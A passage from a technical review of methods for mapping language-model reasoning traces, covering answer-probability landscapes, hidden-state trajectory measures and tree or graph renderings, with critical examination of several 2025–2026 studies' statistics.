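|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 3 / 3 / 3 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Leaning towards one | 2 / 8 / 10 | 0.1 / 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
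| Sure of one | 1 / 49.5 / 49.5 | 0.01 / 0.495 / 0.495 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Torn between two | 1 / 1 / 98 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.72 |

A model that is undecided between two options gets 0.11, while one that is sure of its answer gets 0.74, so the undecided model is scored as far more certain. Two different one-token answers can't both have a perplexity of 1, since each would need a probability of 100%, but only the ratios between perplexities matter. Probabilities of 49%, 49% and 0.5% give the same 0.11.

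Adding options makes this worse. As the probability of one option approaches 100% and the others remain equally unlikely, the measure approaches ln(*k* − 1). With five options, that is 1.39 out of a possible 1.61, so complete certainty looks much like complete indecision. If the other options are not equally unlikely, the value can fall close to zero. The state with 98% on 15, 2% on 24 and 0.01% on 33 scores 0.03. Most of the variation then comes from differences between answers the model is very unlikely to give.

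The measure does work when there are only two options, as in StrategyQA, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. The two coordinates are then the options' probability shares in reverse order, and entropy doesn't depend on order.

Zhou and colleagues give the same sum over distances on their poster and call it the "information entropy". In the paper, they interpret a low value as a strong preference for one option. They also report that uncertainty mostly rises during a trace, which they attribute to the model exploring alternatives. Under the printed formula, the value would also rise if the model went from being split between two options to settling on one.

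Whether this affects the published curves depends on the released code. If the program inverts the distances before taking the entropy, the curves mean what the paper says and only the printed formula is wrong. Readers can check that line of the code before relying on the curves.

Using probability shares throughout would be a simple fix. A state now at (0.01, 0.59, 0.40) would move to (0.95, 0.02, 0.03), and a very unlikely option could no longer dominate its position. The landmarks would become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and only the model's uncertainty would limit how close a state could get to one. The nearest option would stay the same, so consistency wouldn't change.

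### Comparing questions with different numbers of options

The maximum uncertainty also depends on the number of options. It is ln *k* for *k* options, which is 0.69 for two, 1.39 for four and 1.61 for five. Zhou and colleagues map datasets with different numbers of options separately, but they compare uncertainty and other measures across them. They find higher uncertainty on AQuA and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, than on StrategyQA. A gap like that could appear even if the model were equally undecided on all three, because uncertainty on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions can't exceed 0.69. Dividing each value by ln *k* would give every dataset the same maximum, though it wouldn't correct the confusion between distances and probabilities.

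The coordinates have a similar problem because they depend on the number of options, *k*. When a model has no preference, each option's coordinate is 1/*k*. A value of 0.2 for the correct answer therefore means the model has no preference if there are five options, but clearly prefers the correct answer if there are two.

This helps interpret the trace from the previous section, in which the model worked out the correct 28% and then answered C. Zhou and colleagues report a distance to the correct answer of 0.077 at step 11 and 0.182 at the end. The question had five options, so if these distances are normalised, the neutral value is 0.2. The first distance is well below that and the second is only just below it. So after writing "The answer is C", the model was still slightly closer to the correct answer than it would have been with no preference.

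### What the method costs and requires

According to Zhou and colleagues, the method needs one forward pass, or one run of the model over a text, for each pairing of a step with an option. A trace of 21 steps with five options takes 105 passes. A map of 500 traces of that length takes about 52,500 passes, in addition to the work of producing the traces. They note that a separate reward model typically scores a whole trace in one call, although someone has to train it first.

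These passes take fairly little compute. The five passes for one state all begin with the same text, so software that stores the computation for that text only needs to process the few tokens of each option. For the 144-sentence trace used earlier, scoring five options after every sentence takes 720 short passes, while resampling takes 14,400 full continuations.

Because this method needs the model's probabilities, it usually can't be used with closed models. But if the options are single letters, an interface that returns the probabilities of the most likely next tokens can be enough, as long as every option's letter is among them. The map would then be based on the letters rather than the wording of the answers.

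These passes measure only what the model would write if it had to answer immediately. A later section discusses whether that reflects the computation behind its eventual answer.

### Open questions and invented wrong answers

Most questions don't come with a list of options, so Zhou and colleagues extended the method by creating options for questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For each question, they kept the correct answer and had Llama-3.1-8B produce three plausible wrong answers, each with a full chain of reasoning. They then removed by hand the wrong answers that were too easy to dismiss, which left four options per question.

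StrongReject tests whether people can trick a model into helping with harmful requests. It has no numerical answers, so the two options were True and False instead. GPT-4o supplied the correct labels, which were checked by hand. For all three datasets, Llama-3.1-8B wrote ten traces per question.

On all three, Zhou and colleagues report that wrong traces approached a wrong option when they were 60% to 80% complete, while correct traces reached the right one in the final fifth. They consider this the same pattern as in the multiple-choice datasets, where they report that wrong traces had usually settled by 20% to 40%. Wrong traces settle before correct ones in both cases, but the gap is much narrower on these three.

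The flat map is also unnecessary for StrongReject. It has only two options, and their coordinates add up to 1, so one number describes the whole state. A line chart of that number at each step would show everything the landscape shows, without a projection.

Zhou and colleagues regard the quality of the invented options as the main obstacle. People who write exam questions choose wrong answers that a student might reach by overlooking a fact or making an arithmetic mistake. A model may instead produce answers that are obviously wrong. Almost every state would then be nearer to the correct answer, and the map would make the reasoning look better than it is. A model may also repeat the same kind of error in all three wrong answers, so the map would show only a few of the ways the reasoning can go wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest using stronger models to write the options and more randomness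 to vary them.

Better-written options may still leave out the answer the model reaches. Suppose the pens question were open and the options were the correct answer, 15, and three invented ones, 12, 20 and 24. If a model added the nine pens and got 33, the map would have no point for its answer. The method would still place the state by how likely the four listed answers are, possibly close to 15. Showing the model the options, as in the original multiple-choice set-up, would make such cases rarer, but the model would then no longer be solving an open question. It could work backwards from the options or pick the one nearest to its result.

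One alternative that Zhou and colleagues propose for future work would avoid this problem. A researcher would sample many traces, collect the final answers, group those with similar meanings and use each group as an option. An automatic check would decide which group was correct. Every common answer would then have a place on the map, although a rare wrong answer might still be missing.

They also suggest turning each question into a yes-or-no question, so that "What is the capital of France?" becomes "Is Paris the capital of France?" "Yes" and "no" are then both believable answers, and the uncertainty formula works as intended with only two options. But checking a proposed answer is a different task from finding one, and a model may reason quite differently.

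Computer programs are harder still, because many different programs can solve the same problem. Zhou and colleagues propose sampling many programs, running tests on each, and separating those that pass enough tests from those that don't. The researcher would then group similar programs within each set and use the centre of each group as a landmark. This centre is an average and may not correspond to any actual program. Answer distance requires a text whose probability the model can compute, so the researcher would have to choose a real program from each group to represent it.

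## Placing each step by the model's hidden states

Researchers who place steps by hidden states don't need a list of possible answers, but they have to work out what a position or movement in the hidden-state space represents. In Llama 3.1 8B, this space has 4,096 dimensions.

### Which layer and which token

Sun and colleagues let the model write its whole answer, then run the finished text through it again and save the hidden states. A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so the second pass gives the same states as the first. Llama 3.1 8B produces 33 vectors for each token, one from the initial embedding and one from each of its 32 layers. A trace of 200 tokens therefore yields 6,600 vectors, and the researcher has to choose which of them make up the path.

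In the early layers, a hidden state mostly reflects the token and its neighbours, while in the last layers it is close to the model's prediction of the next token. Sun and colleagues measure movement in the final layer. Gjølbye and colleagues take five evenly spaced layers and report the median, which is safer because the result can depend on the layer. For a typical reasoning model on their Boolean satisfiability problems, the correlation between difficulty and the directness of the path was about −0.30 at one layer and +0.49 at another.

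A map also depends on which tokens' hidden states it uses. Sun and colleagues take the states before each "Step" marker, so their points follow the steps of the solution. Gjølbye and colleagues sample every ten tokens, regardless of where a step begins or ends.

A researcher could also average the vectors of all the tokens in a step. The result would depend less on a single full stop or line break, but more on the length of the step. An average of 40 varied vectors usually lies closer to the centre of the cloud than an average of five, so long and short steps could appear in different places even if their content was similar. All the studies in this section use single tokens.

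### Measuring a path

Suppose a trace gives the states *h*<sub>0</sub>, *h*<sub>1</sub>, …, *h*<sub>*T*</sub>. The path length *L* adds up all the moves between neighbouring states, the net displacement Δ is the straight-line distance from the first state to the last, and directness *D* is their ratio:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert, \qquad \Delta = \lVert h_T - h_0 \rVert, \qquad D = \frac{\Delta}{L}$$

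Directness is 1 for a perfectly straight path and close to 0 for a path that wanders a long way and ends near its start.

Curvature measures how sharply a path bends. For three successive states *A*, *B* and *C*, Gjølbye and colleagues use Menger curvature, which is one over the radius of the circle through the three points:

$$\kappa = \frac{4 \times \text{area of triangle } ABC}{|AB| \cdot |BC| \cdot |AC|}$$

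If a path goes 3 units east and then 4 units north, its length is 7 and its displacement is 5, so its directness is about 0.71. The triangle has an area of 6, which gives a curvature of 24/60, or 0.4. Doubling every distance would leave the directness unchanged but halve the curvature, so raw curvature isn't comparable between models whose vectors differ in size. Gjølbye and colleagues calculate the standard deviation of the curvature along each trace, which measures how unevenly the path bends. They compare it only within one model and layer.

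All of these measures use the full vectors, so the distortions of a flat map, which a later section covers, don't affect them.

### Step numbers in the hidden states

Sun and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The Base version has learned only to continue text, the Instruct version has also learned to follow instructions, and R1-Distill was trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. All three solved GSM8K problems in the "Step 1:" format.

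The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a hidden state as input. Each probe learned to distinguish the states before one marker, such as "Step 3", from all the others. For "Step 1", accuracy was above 0.99 at every layer in all three models. However, the state before "Step 1" comes before any reasoning, and the prompt always ends with "Solution:", so the probe may be detecting only that ending.

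Later steps were harder to identify. At the first layer, the probes for "Step 5" had an accuracy of 0.58 for Base and 0.77 for R1-Distill, and they passed 0.90 only after layer 6. For the states before the final answer, accuracy at the first layer was already above 0.99 for R1-Distill, compared with 0.93 for Base and 0.80 for Instruct. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning training makes the end of the reasoning recognisable at earlier layers. But a state at the first layer contains little beyond the token itself, so the high accuracy may only mean that R1-Distill puts the same characters before most of its final answers.

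The probes also worked on data they had not been trained on. Probes moved from one model to another usually had an accuracy above 0.90 at the best layer. Probes trained on GSM8K scored between 0.85 and 1.00 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and between 0.83 and 0.93 on GSM8K answers in a free format.

A useful baseline for these accuracies is a program that always answers "not step 5", which would be right about 90% of the time. Instruct's traces have a median of 4 steps and a mean of 4.5, so at most half of them have a fifth step, and the states before "Step 5" make up no more than about a tenth of the total. The probe scored 0.88 on free-format answers. It still detects some signal, since probes that Sun and colleagues trained on shuffled labels averaged only 0.59, but a score that weighted both classes equally would show more clearly how much.

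### Progress or only position?

Sun and colleagues conclude that the hidden states track progress through the reasoning and not just surface formatting. The transfer to answers without "Step" markers is evidence against the simplest formatting explanation. However, later steps come after more text in every format and dataset, so a state that encoded only the amount of text so far could produce all of these results. Before writing "Step 4", the model also needs some record that the last marker was "Step 3", so it would be surprising if a probe could not find the number.

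When traces differ in length, a step's number does not show how much of the solution is complete. The third step finishes a three-step solution but is less than halfway through a seven-step one, and the probes learn to put both in the same class. Sun and colleagues treat the probes' transfer between models with median trace lengths of 4, 5 and 6 steps as evidence that they track progress. It looks more like evidence that the probes track step number, since "Step 3" remains recognisable as "Step 3" however much work is left.

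A better test would compare states with the same step number and a similar number of preceding tokens, to see whether a probe can predict what share of the solution is complete. The shuffled labels show only that the probes don't fit arbitrary labels as well as the real ones.

### Signs of a wrong answer

The same study looked at how far the hidden state moves between steps in right and wrong traces. These are the average distances in the final layer for Instruct on GSM8K:

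| Move | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

Right and wrong traces start with moves of almost the same size. In the last move, the wrong ones travel about 12% less.

Sun and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict from hidden states whether the final answer would be correct. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen correct trace above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers using the move from step 1 to step 2 had an average AUC of 0.63 across layers. Those using late-step features, which combine the state just before the answer marker with the last move between steps, averaged 0.83 and reached 0.87 at layer 29.

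The state before the answer marker averages 0.81 on its own, so the path adds only 0.02. When Sun and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and took the best layer, even this small advantage disappeared:

| Information given to the classifier | AUC at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.65 ± 0.02 |
| Next-token predictions read from the layers at step boundaries | 0.77 ± 0.03 |
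| Late-step features | 0.85 ± 0.04 |
| State before the answer marker | 0.86 ± 0.02 |

The researchers argue that correctness shows in how the model reaches its final state, not just in the final state itself. These figures don't support that, because the final state alone predicts correctness equally well. The hidden states do contain information about correctness beyond the number of steps, since the AUC was still 0.85 when the researchers balanced right and wrong traces by length.

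The best predictions come at the end of the reasoning, although Sun and colleagues describe their work as prediction in the middle of it. In the pens trace from earlier, the state before the answer marker would come after "24 − 9 = 15", when the model only has to repeat the 15. Predictions from early states score 0.63, no better than predictions from the number of steps. A later section covers the separate problem of finding which step went wrong.

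The predictor also depends heavily on the kind of text. When trained on GSM8K, it scored 0.87 on that dataset, 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU. It scored only 0.60 on free-format GSM8K answers, although the questions were of the same kind, so much of what it learned must be specific to the step-by-step format.

### Moving the hidden states

Sun and colleagues also tried to improve answers while the model was writing them. Inserting "Wait, let me double check." before every final answer lowered accuracy by 30.5 percentage points. Inserting it only in the 12.3% of traces that the predictor flagged as likely to be wrong lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The best text insertion was another "Step" marker in the flagged traces, which raised accuracy by 0.9 points. It corrected 26 of the 90 wrong answers the predictor had flagged but made 14 right ones wrong, for a net gain of 12 answers out of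 1,319.

Steering changes the hidden states directly. The researchers took the hidden-state vectors from correct training traces, reduced them to 128 dimensions, averaged them at each step number, and called the result an ideal trajectory. While the model solves a new problem, their program measures how far the model's state is from the ideal position at each step. If that distance, or the running total of distances, passes a threshold, the program moves the state part of the way toward the ideal position.

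Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems, but barely changed on problems with up to five steps. The unrounded percentages are consistent with groups of 171 six-step and 65 seven-step problems, so the gains would be 13 and 5 more correct answers. These gains are encouraging but small, and it would be useful to compare them with the effect of a push of the same size in a random direction.

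Steering can also change the length of a trace. Sun and colleagues calculated the average difference between the states before the answer marker and those before the step markers. Adding this difference to the current state made the model finish sooner, and subtracting it made the model continue. At low steering strengths, accuracy changed by about one point. At higher strengths, the model repeated its steps in a loop, so the extra text no longer added reasoning.

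### Why longer paths look less direct

Directness falls as a trace gets longer, even if nothing else about the movement changes. Distances between neighbouring steps largely avoid this problem.

A random walk shows why. Suppose each of *N* moves has length 1 and a direction independent of the others. The path length is *N*. The squared displacement is

$$\Delta^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert v_i \rVert^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} v_i \cdot v_j$$

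where *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is the *i*-th move. Every term in the first sum is 1, and the terms in the second average out to zero because the directions are independent. So Δ² is about *N*, Δ is about √*N*, and directness is roughly √*N*/*N*, or 1/√*N*. That is 0.10 for 100 moves and 0.05 for 400. If a model writes four times as much on a hard problem, its path will look half as direct although it moves by exactly the same rule.

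Gjølbye and colleagues built their study around this effect. They compared six pairs of models on the 1,500 programming, mathematics and satisfiability problems described earlier. Each pair had a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same family, such as QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

To put the problems on one scale of difficulty, they used a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It treats the chance that model *j* solves problem *i* as

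$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

where *θ*<sub>*j*</sub> is the ability of the model and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> the difficulty of the problem. They fitted these numbers to the results of 32 models. The difficulties agreed moderately with existing labels such as contest ratings, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.56.

Removing the effect of length takes one more calculation. For each model and layer, they fit a line that predicts directness from the logarithm of the number of tokens:

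$$D_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln N_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The remainder *ε*<sub>*i*</sub> is positive when a path is more direct than expected for its length. They then correlate these remainders with difficulty.

For reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and raw directness was −0.73, so harder problems seemed to produce much more roundabout paths. After the correction it was +0.41. The corrected medians for all three domains were:

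| Domain | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Reasoning models and ordinary models differ clearly only in programming. In mathematics, very little remains after the effect of length is removed, and in satisfiability the two kinds of model behave much alike. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore don't claim that reasoning training has one general effect on the paths.

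### What the corrected result means

On programming problems, the first 10% of a reasoning model's trace gives nearly the same correlation as the whole trace. The median correlation is +0.40 among correct traces but only +0.10 among wrong ones.

A direct path through hidden states need not correspond to an argument that goes straight to the answer. Gjølbye and colleagues had three language models label each sentence of the programming traces by its role in the reasoning. In the four models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, changes of strategy and expressions of doubt were associated with the corrected pattern, although one might expect them to make the path less direct.

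The researchers also checked whether the pattern comes from a simple record of difficulty in the hidden states. In one model, they found the directions that predict difficulty and removed them until a probe could predict almost nothing. The correlation between difficulty and corrected directness stayed the same to three decimal places. Pushing the states along the main difficulty direction had no more effect than pushing them in a random one. So a probe can predict difficulty from these states, but that information doesn't seem to shape the path, and the cause of the pattern remains unknown.

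The reliability of the result depends partly on the correction for length. Random walks of 100, 400 and 1,600 moves have a directness of about 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025. The best straight-line fit of directness against the logarithm of length gives 0.096, 0.058 and 0.021. The 400-move walk therefore looks less direct than expected and the other two look more direct, although all three follow the same rule.

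Using 1/√*N* instead of the logarithm removes this error, and Gjølbye and colleagues found that the two corrections agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But a correction that takes logarithms of both directness and length produced a ranking unrelated to the first correction's (−0.003), and one that compares traces within groups of similar length tended to reverse it (−0.62). They report that the gap between reasoning and ordinary models on programming appears with all four corrections, though its size varies. The direction of the gap is therefore better supported than the figure of +0.41.

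Real hidden states may not move like a random walk. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) measured the cosine of the angle between each move and the next, which is 1 for a straight path and averages 0 for a random walk. The cosine was about −0.4 in all four domains and for both sizes of model. He suggests that different parts of the model push its state in opposite directions. A simpler possibility is that each state is roughly an independent draw from the same cloud of points, which would give a cosine of about −0.5 because a move out to a distant state tends to be followed by a move back.

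For independent points, the distance from first to last is no greater on average than the distance between neighbours. Directness therefore falls as 1/*N*, from 0.01 at 100 moves to 0.0025 at 400. Anderson used every token and only the final layer, so his result may not apply to states taken every ten tokens, but it is a reason to measure how directness falls with length in each dataset before choosing a correction.

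### Scale, layers and conversations

Anderson compared Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. His main finding is that legal reasoning "crystallizes" in the larger one. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 501 to 274 for law but stayed at 501 for mathematics. But he calculated these numbers from the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They measure how the models represent legal questions and give little information about the paths that follow.

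One of Anderson's measures does use the path, by comparing the directions of different traces' overall displacements. In law, these directions were more similar in the larger model, with an average cosine of 0.94 to their common direction, compared with 0.72 in the smaller model. Every trace was supposed to end with a verdict in a fixed format, so the larger model may just have followed that format more reliably. Anderson stopped all traces at 512 tokens, and his methods include no correction for length.

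*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) takes change across layers into account. Its score measures how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next, and gives most weight to the layers that change the state most at that token. In reasoning models, correct traces tended to score higher, especially on mathematics and science questions. Unlike the classifiers of Sun and colleagues, the score needs no training.

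The score is an average per token, so it doesn't automatically grow with length. But wrong traces are often longer, and counting tokens predicts correctness about as well as the score does. On MATH-500, the token count matched or beat the score in four of five reasoning models. Furuya and Tanimura controlled for length by comparing traces of similar length, and the score still separated right from wrong answers, but they tested this on only one model, Qwen3-4B, and one dataset, MATH-500.

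Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with several turns in *Geometry of Divergence*, taking one hidden state at the end of each user message. They too used the cosine between successive moves, which they call temporal curvature. The tasks included simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. In all six combinations of task and model, failed conversations had average cosines 0.03 to 0.15 lower than successful ones, so their paths reversed direction more.

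Liang and colleagues acknowledge that failed conversations are longer, but say that taking one state per turn removes the effect of length. This is true when they compare turn 5 of one conversation with turn 5 of another, as they do for mathematics. However, their main comparison averages over each whole conversation, and only long conversations have late turns. If reversals become more common late in any conversation, failed ones will have a lower average just because they last longer.

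They also used the measures to decide when the model should think at length before replying. Success in the customer-service tasks rose from 24.1% without such thinking to 39.6%. But all of these policies also made the model think on the first two turns, which alone raised success to about 35% in their results. The hidden states can therefore account for at most about five of the 15.5 points gained.

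## Drawing a trace as a tree or graph

A tree or graph shows each step of a trace as readable text in a box, with lines linking it to the earlier steps it follows from. This avoids axes with no obvious meaning, but the lines can represent different things, and some show a search that never took place.

### Recorded branches and inferred ones

A search tree records branches that the model proposed, whereas a tree drawn from an ordinary chain of thought is a reader's interpretation. Such a tree may show a dead end followed by a fresh start from the question, but the model still had the dead end in its input when it wrote the fresh start.

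Some diagrams look like records of a search, although no program ran one. *ReasonGraph* (Li, Shareghi and Collier, 2025) presents a web tool that draws the output of six prompting methods. One is beam search, which normally keeps only the best few partial solutions at each level. In this version, the prompt asks the model to explore several paths and score each node from 0 to 1. The model writes the whole tree as tagged text, which the tool reads and draws.

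In an example from Li and colleagues, a journalist wants to become a book editor. One path has scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.8. Another shares the first node but continues with 0.7 and 0.8, for a total of 2.2. One of their screenshots shows a prompt to explore all paths fully whatever their scores, so the scores don't stop any branch early. The model also writes the branches one after another in the same text, so later ones may depend on earlier ones. Li and colleagues report that their parser is nearly 100% accurate on properly formatted output, so the picture matches the tags, but the model may not have compared the paths in the way the picture suggests.

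### Eight sentences, two trees

When a tree has to be inferred from the text, two careful readers can draw very different ones. Suppose a shop sells pens in packs of 6 and boxes of 10, and Mia needs exactly 32. In this invented trace, a model writes:

1. I need some 6s and 10s that add up to 32.
2. Try three boxes first, which makes 30.
3. That leaves 2, and no pack is that small.
4. So try two boxes, which makes 20.
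5. That leaves 12, which is two packs.
6. Wait, is there another way, with one box?
7. That leaves 22, which isn't a multiple of 6.
8. So the answer is two boxes and two packs.

| Sentence | Parent if a line means "continues from" | Parent if a line means "prompted by" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | 7 |

With the first meaning, sentences 2, 4 and 6 all connect back to the question, and each starts an attempt with a different number of boxes. The tree has three branches, two of which are dead ends, and its longest path is four sentences. With the second meaning, the failure with three boxes prompts the attempt with two, and finding a solution prompts a check for others. The tree is then a single path of eight sentences with no dead ends. Both meanings are reasonable, so a count of branches or dead ends means little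 unless the researcher has defined what a line represents.

### From text to graph in ReasoningLens

*ReasoningLens* automates this kind of reading. It cuts the trace at words that often signal a change of direction, such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", then labels each piece by what it does. Three labels describe strategy: decomposition splits the problem into parts, backtracking drops a failed attempt and returns to an earlier point, and validation checks a result. The other three cover routine work: recalling a fact, carrying out a procedure, and stating an assumption or interim result.

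Next, a language model groups neighbouring pieces into larger nodes, such as a reasoning step, an intermediate answer or a check. Finally, it links these nodes and labels each link as ordinary reasoning, backtracking or checking. A user sees the large nodes first and can open one to see the smaller pieces inside.

With only the cue words above, the program would cut the eight sentences once, just before "Wait", so the failed attempt with three boxes and the successful one with two would be in the same piece. Since the larger nodes consist of whole pieces, the top level of the graph couldn't show these attempts as separate branches.

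One published example maps a 32-section trace about the probability that three random points on a circle form an acute triangle. Sections 1 to 5 become a decomposition node, sections 6 to 23 (more than half of the trace) a single reasoning step, section 24 an intermediate answer and section 25 a check. Section 24 contains a planted error, an integral given as 1/4 instead of 1/8, but its node would have the same label if the integral were right.

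The team tested the program on 130 traces. GPT-5.4 wrote the reference graphs, and people reviewed them and discarded the unreliable ones. A node from the program matches a reference node if at least half of the sections covered by either node are covered by both. Depending on which of five models did the labelling, 70.9% to 79.5% of matched nodes had the right type. This score ignores unmatched nodes, so a graph that contained only four of eight reference nodes would score 100% if those four had the right labels.

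A second measure compares the whole graphs:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{Z}$$

Here *d* is the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into the other, where a change adds, deletes or relabels a node or link. *Z* is the total number of nodes and links in the two graphs. The models scored between 68.0% and 72.3%. If each graph has eight nodes and seven links, *Z* is 30, and a similarity of 70% means that nine changes are needed to turn one graph into the other. Two graphs with the same layout would score at least 50% even if every label were different.

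The scores vary little between the five models. The team takes this as evidence of a robust design, but the models may all have trouble with the same ambiguous passages.

A separate module looks for errors that GPT-5.4 had planted in the traces. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the five models overall, it found 97.0% of the safety problems but only 48.2% of the logical errors. A graph with no errors marked on it is therefore weak evidence that the logic is sound.

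### Measuring agreement between labellers

The reference graphs are also just one interpretation of the text, so agreement with them doesn't show that the labels are well defined. To test the definitions, at least two people have to label the same traces independently, and *ReasoningLens* reports no such comparison.

The simplest measure, the share of decisions on which the labellers agree, is misleading for links. Suppose two people each drew one of the two trees of the pens trace. They chose the same parent for only four of the seven sentences that have one. But the eight sentences form 28 pairs, and the two people agree on 22 of them, or 79%, mostly because neither drew a link. With 100 sentences, there are 4,950 pairs and only 99 links in each tree, so two people who shared no links would still agree on 96% of the pairs.

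Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*<sub>*o*</sub> is the observed share of disagreements, and *D*<sub>*e*</sub> is the share expected if the same labels were assigned at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the two pens trees, *D*<sub>*o*</sub> is 6/28, or 0.21, and *D*<sub>*e*</sub> is about 0.38, so alpha is only 0.44.

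Lee and colleagues report much better agreement for their scheme, which has eight types of node and 14 types of link. Four people labelled 31 traces, with two on each trace. Alpha was 0.89 for the node types and 0.92 for the links, both above the usual standard of 0.8. The labellers disagreed most often about whether a sentence was reasoning or something else, such as planning.

These figures are probably close to the best case. The labellers were all authors of the paper, and one of them had already cut every trace into steps, so they couldn't disagree about the cuts. Alpha also treats every pair of steps as an equally likely place for a link, although most links join steps that are close together. Two people who linked each sentence to the one before would agree perfectly. In the pens trace, all three disagreements are about whether a sentence links back further than the previous one. Reporting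 agreement separately for the cuts, the labels, the short links and the long links would be more informative.

Automatic labels are less reliable. Lee and colleagues used Gemini models to label another 1,260 traces. They scored the labels with F1, which combines the share of true labels found with the share of proposed labels that are right. Measured against the human labels, the models' labels scored 0.865 for nodes but only 0.646 for links. When people instead corrected 30 of the automatically labelled traces, the original labels scored 0.909 for nodes and 0.869 for links against the corrected ones. Someone who starts from a model's labels may leave debatable ones alone, so 0.646 is the safer estimate for links.

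### Graphs of an agent's actions

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running code. *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws what a research agent does rather than what it writes in its chain of thought. The agent reports each finished subtask to a second model, the monitor, which turns the report into a node and chooses its parents from the existing nodes. The monitor's instructions require each parent to be a step the new one logically depends on, not simply the step before it. A parser rejects links that would form a loop and nodes with missing parents.

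The nodes therefore come from reported actions, but the links are a model's interpretation. Five experts who used the system in seven research tasks judged 101 of 103 nodes and 120 of 125 links to be correct.

These counts appear to cover only the links in the graph, not the missing ones. Gao and colleagues describe cases in which the monitor left out a necessary set-up step or failed to connect some experiments to the final report. After a long run, it sometimes attached a new branch to the end of the previous one, which made independent work look sequential.

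The agent's instructions also exclude debugging and exploratory work from what it reports, so the graph may omit failed attempts and look tidier than the run. This could be a problem for someone trying to find out why an experiment failed.

### Whether a tree's shape predicts the right answer

*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the shape of a reasoning tree can help predict if the answer is right, using a program called LCoT2Tree. A language model first summarises the trace as a numbered list of key steps. The program then cuts the trace at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and the language model assigns each piece to one or more of the key steps and labels it as a continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification.

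If a piece belongs to a later key step than the previous piece, LCoT2Tree places it underneath. Otherwise, the program goes back up the tree and starts a new branch. Two successive pieces about the same key step therefore become separate branches, even if the second just continues the first. Lee and colleagues compared six labelling schemes and report that LCoT2Tree is one of three that nobody had validated with several human labellers.

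For each of five models and four datasets, Jiang and colleagues collected 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong responses. They trained a neural network on the trees and compared it with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that used only the length of the response. Guessing would be right half the time. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

| Dataset | Accuracy from length alone | Accuracy from the tree |
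|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.1% | 78.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 65.0% | 69.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 80.6% | 81.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 60.0% | 72.5% |

The trees always did better, though only slightly on programming. However, the comparison doesn't separate shape from length. Each node in the tree includes the number of tokens written so far, so the network also has the length and can use it more flexibly than the regression. If very short and very long responses were both usually wrong, the network could learn that, but the regression can only learn that longer is better or worse. A fairer baseline would give the same network the same token counts with the links shuffled.

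The trees may also reveal what kind of question the model was answering. For one model, the network could tell MATH trees from GPQA trees 83.5% of the time, while predictions based on length were no better than guessing. Some of the large gain on MMLU-Pro could therefore come from recognising subjects in which the model is weak. The 2,000 programming responses came from only 167 problems, and Jiang and colleagues describe dividing the responses rather than the problems into training and test sets. If they divided the responses at random, almost every problem in the test set would also have been in the training set.

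Choosing between several responses to the same question avoids this difficulty. With ten responses to each of a set of hard programming problems, the tree network picked a correct one 61.5% of the time for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, compared with 56.9% for picking the shortest. These percentages fit a set of 65 problems, which would mean 40 problems with a correct pick against 37.

On MATH, the response the network scored highest was correct 66.0% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the most common answer. Weighting the votes by the network's scores raised the accuracy of voting to 82.5%, but made no difference for QwQ-32B. The shape of a tree may therefore contain some information about correctness, but this test gives little reason to prefer it to a simple vote.

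Jiang and colleagues also looked at which parts of the trees most influenced the network's predictions. In wrong responses they found both too much branching and long jumps with hardly any branching. They counted these patterns in 100 wrong responses, but without the same count for correct ones, it isn't clear how well the patterns distinguish the two.

### Cycles in hidden-state graphs

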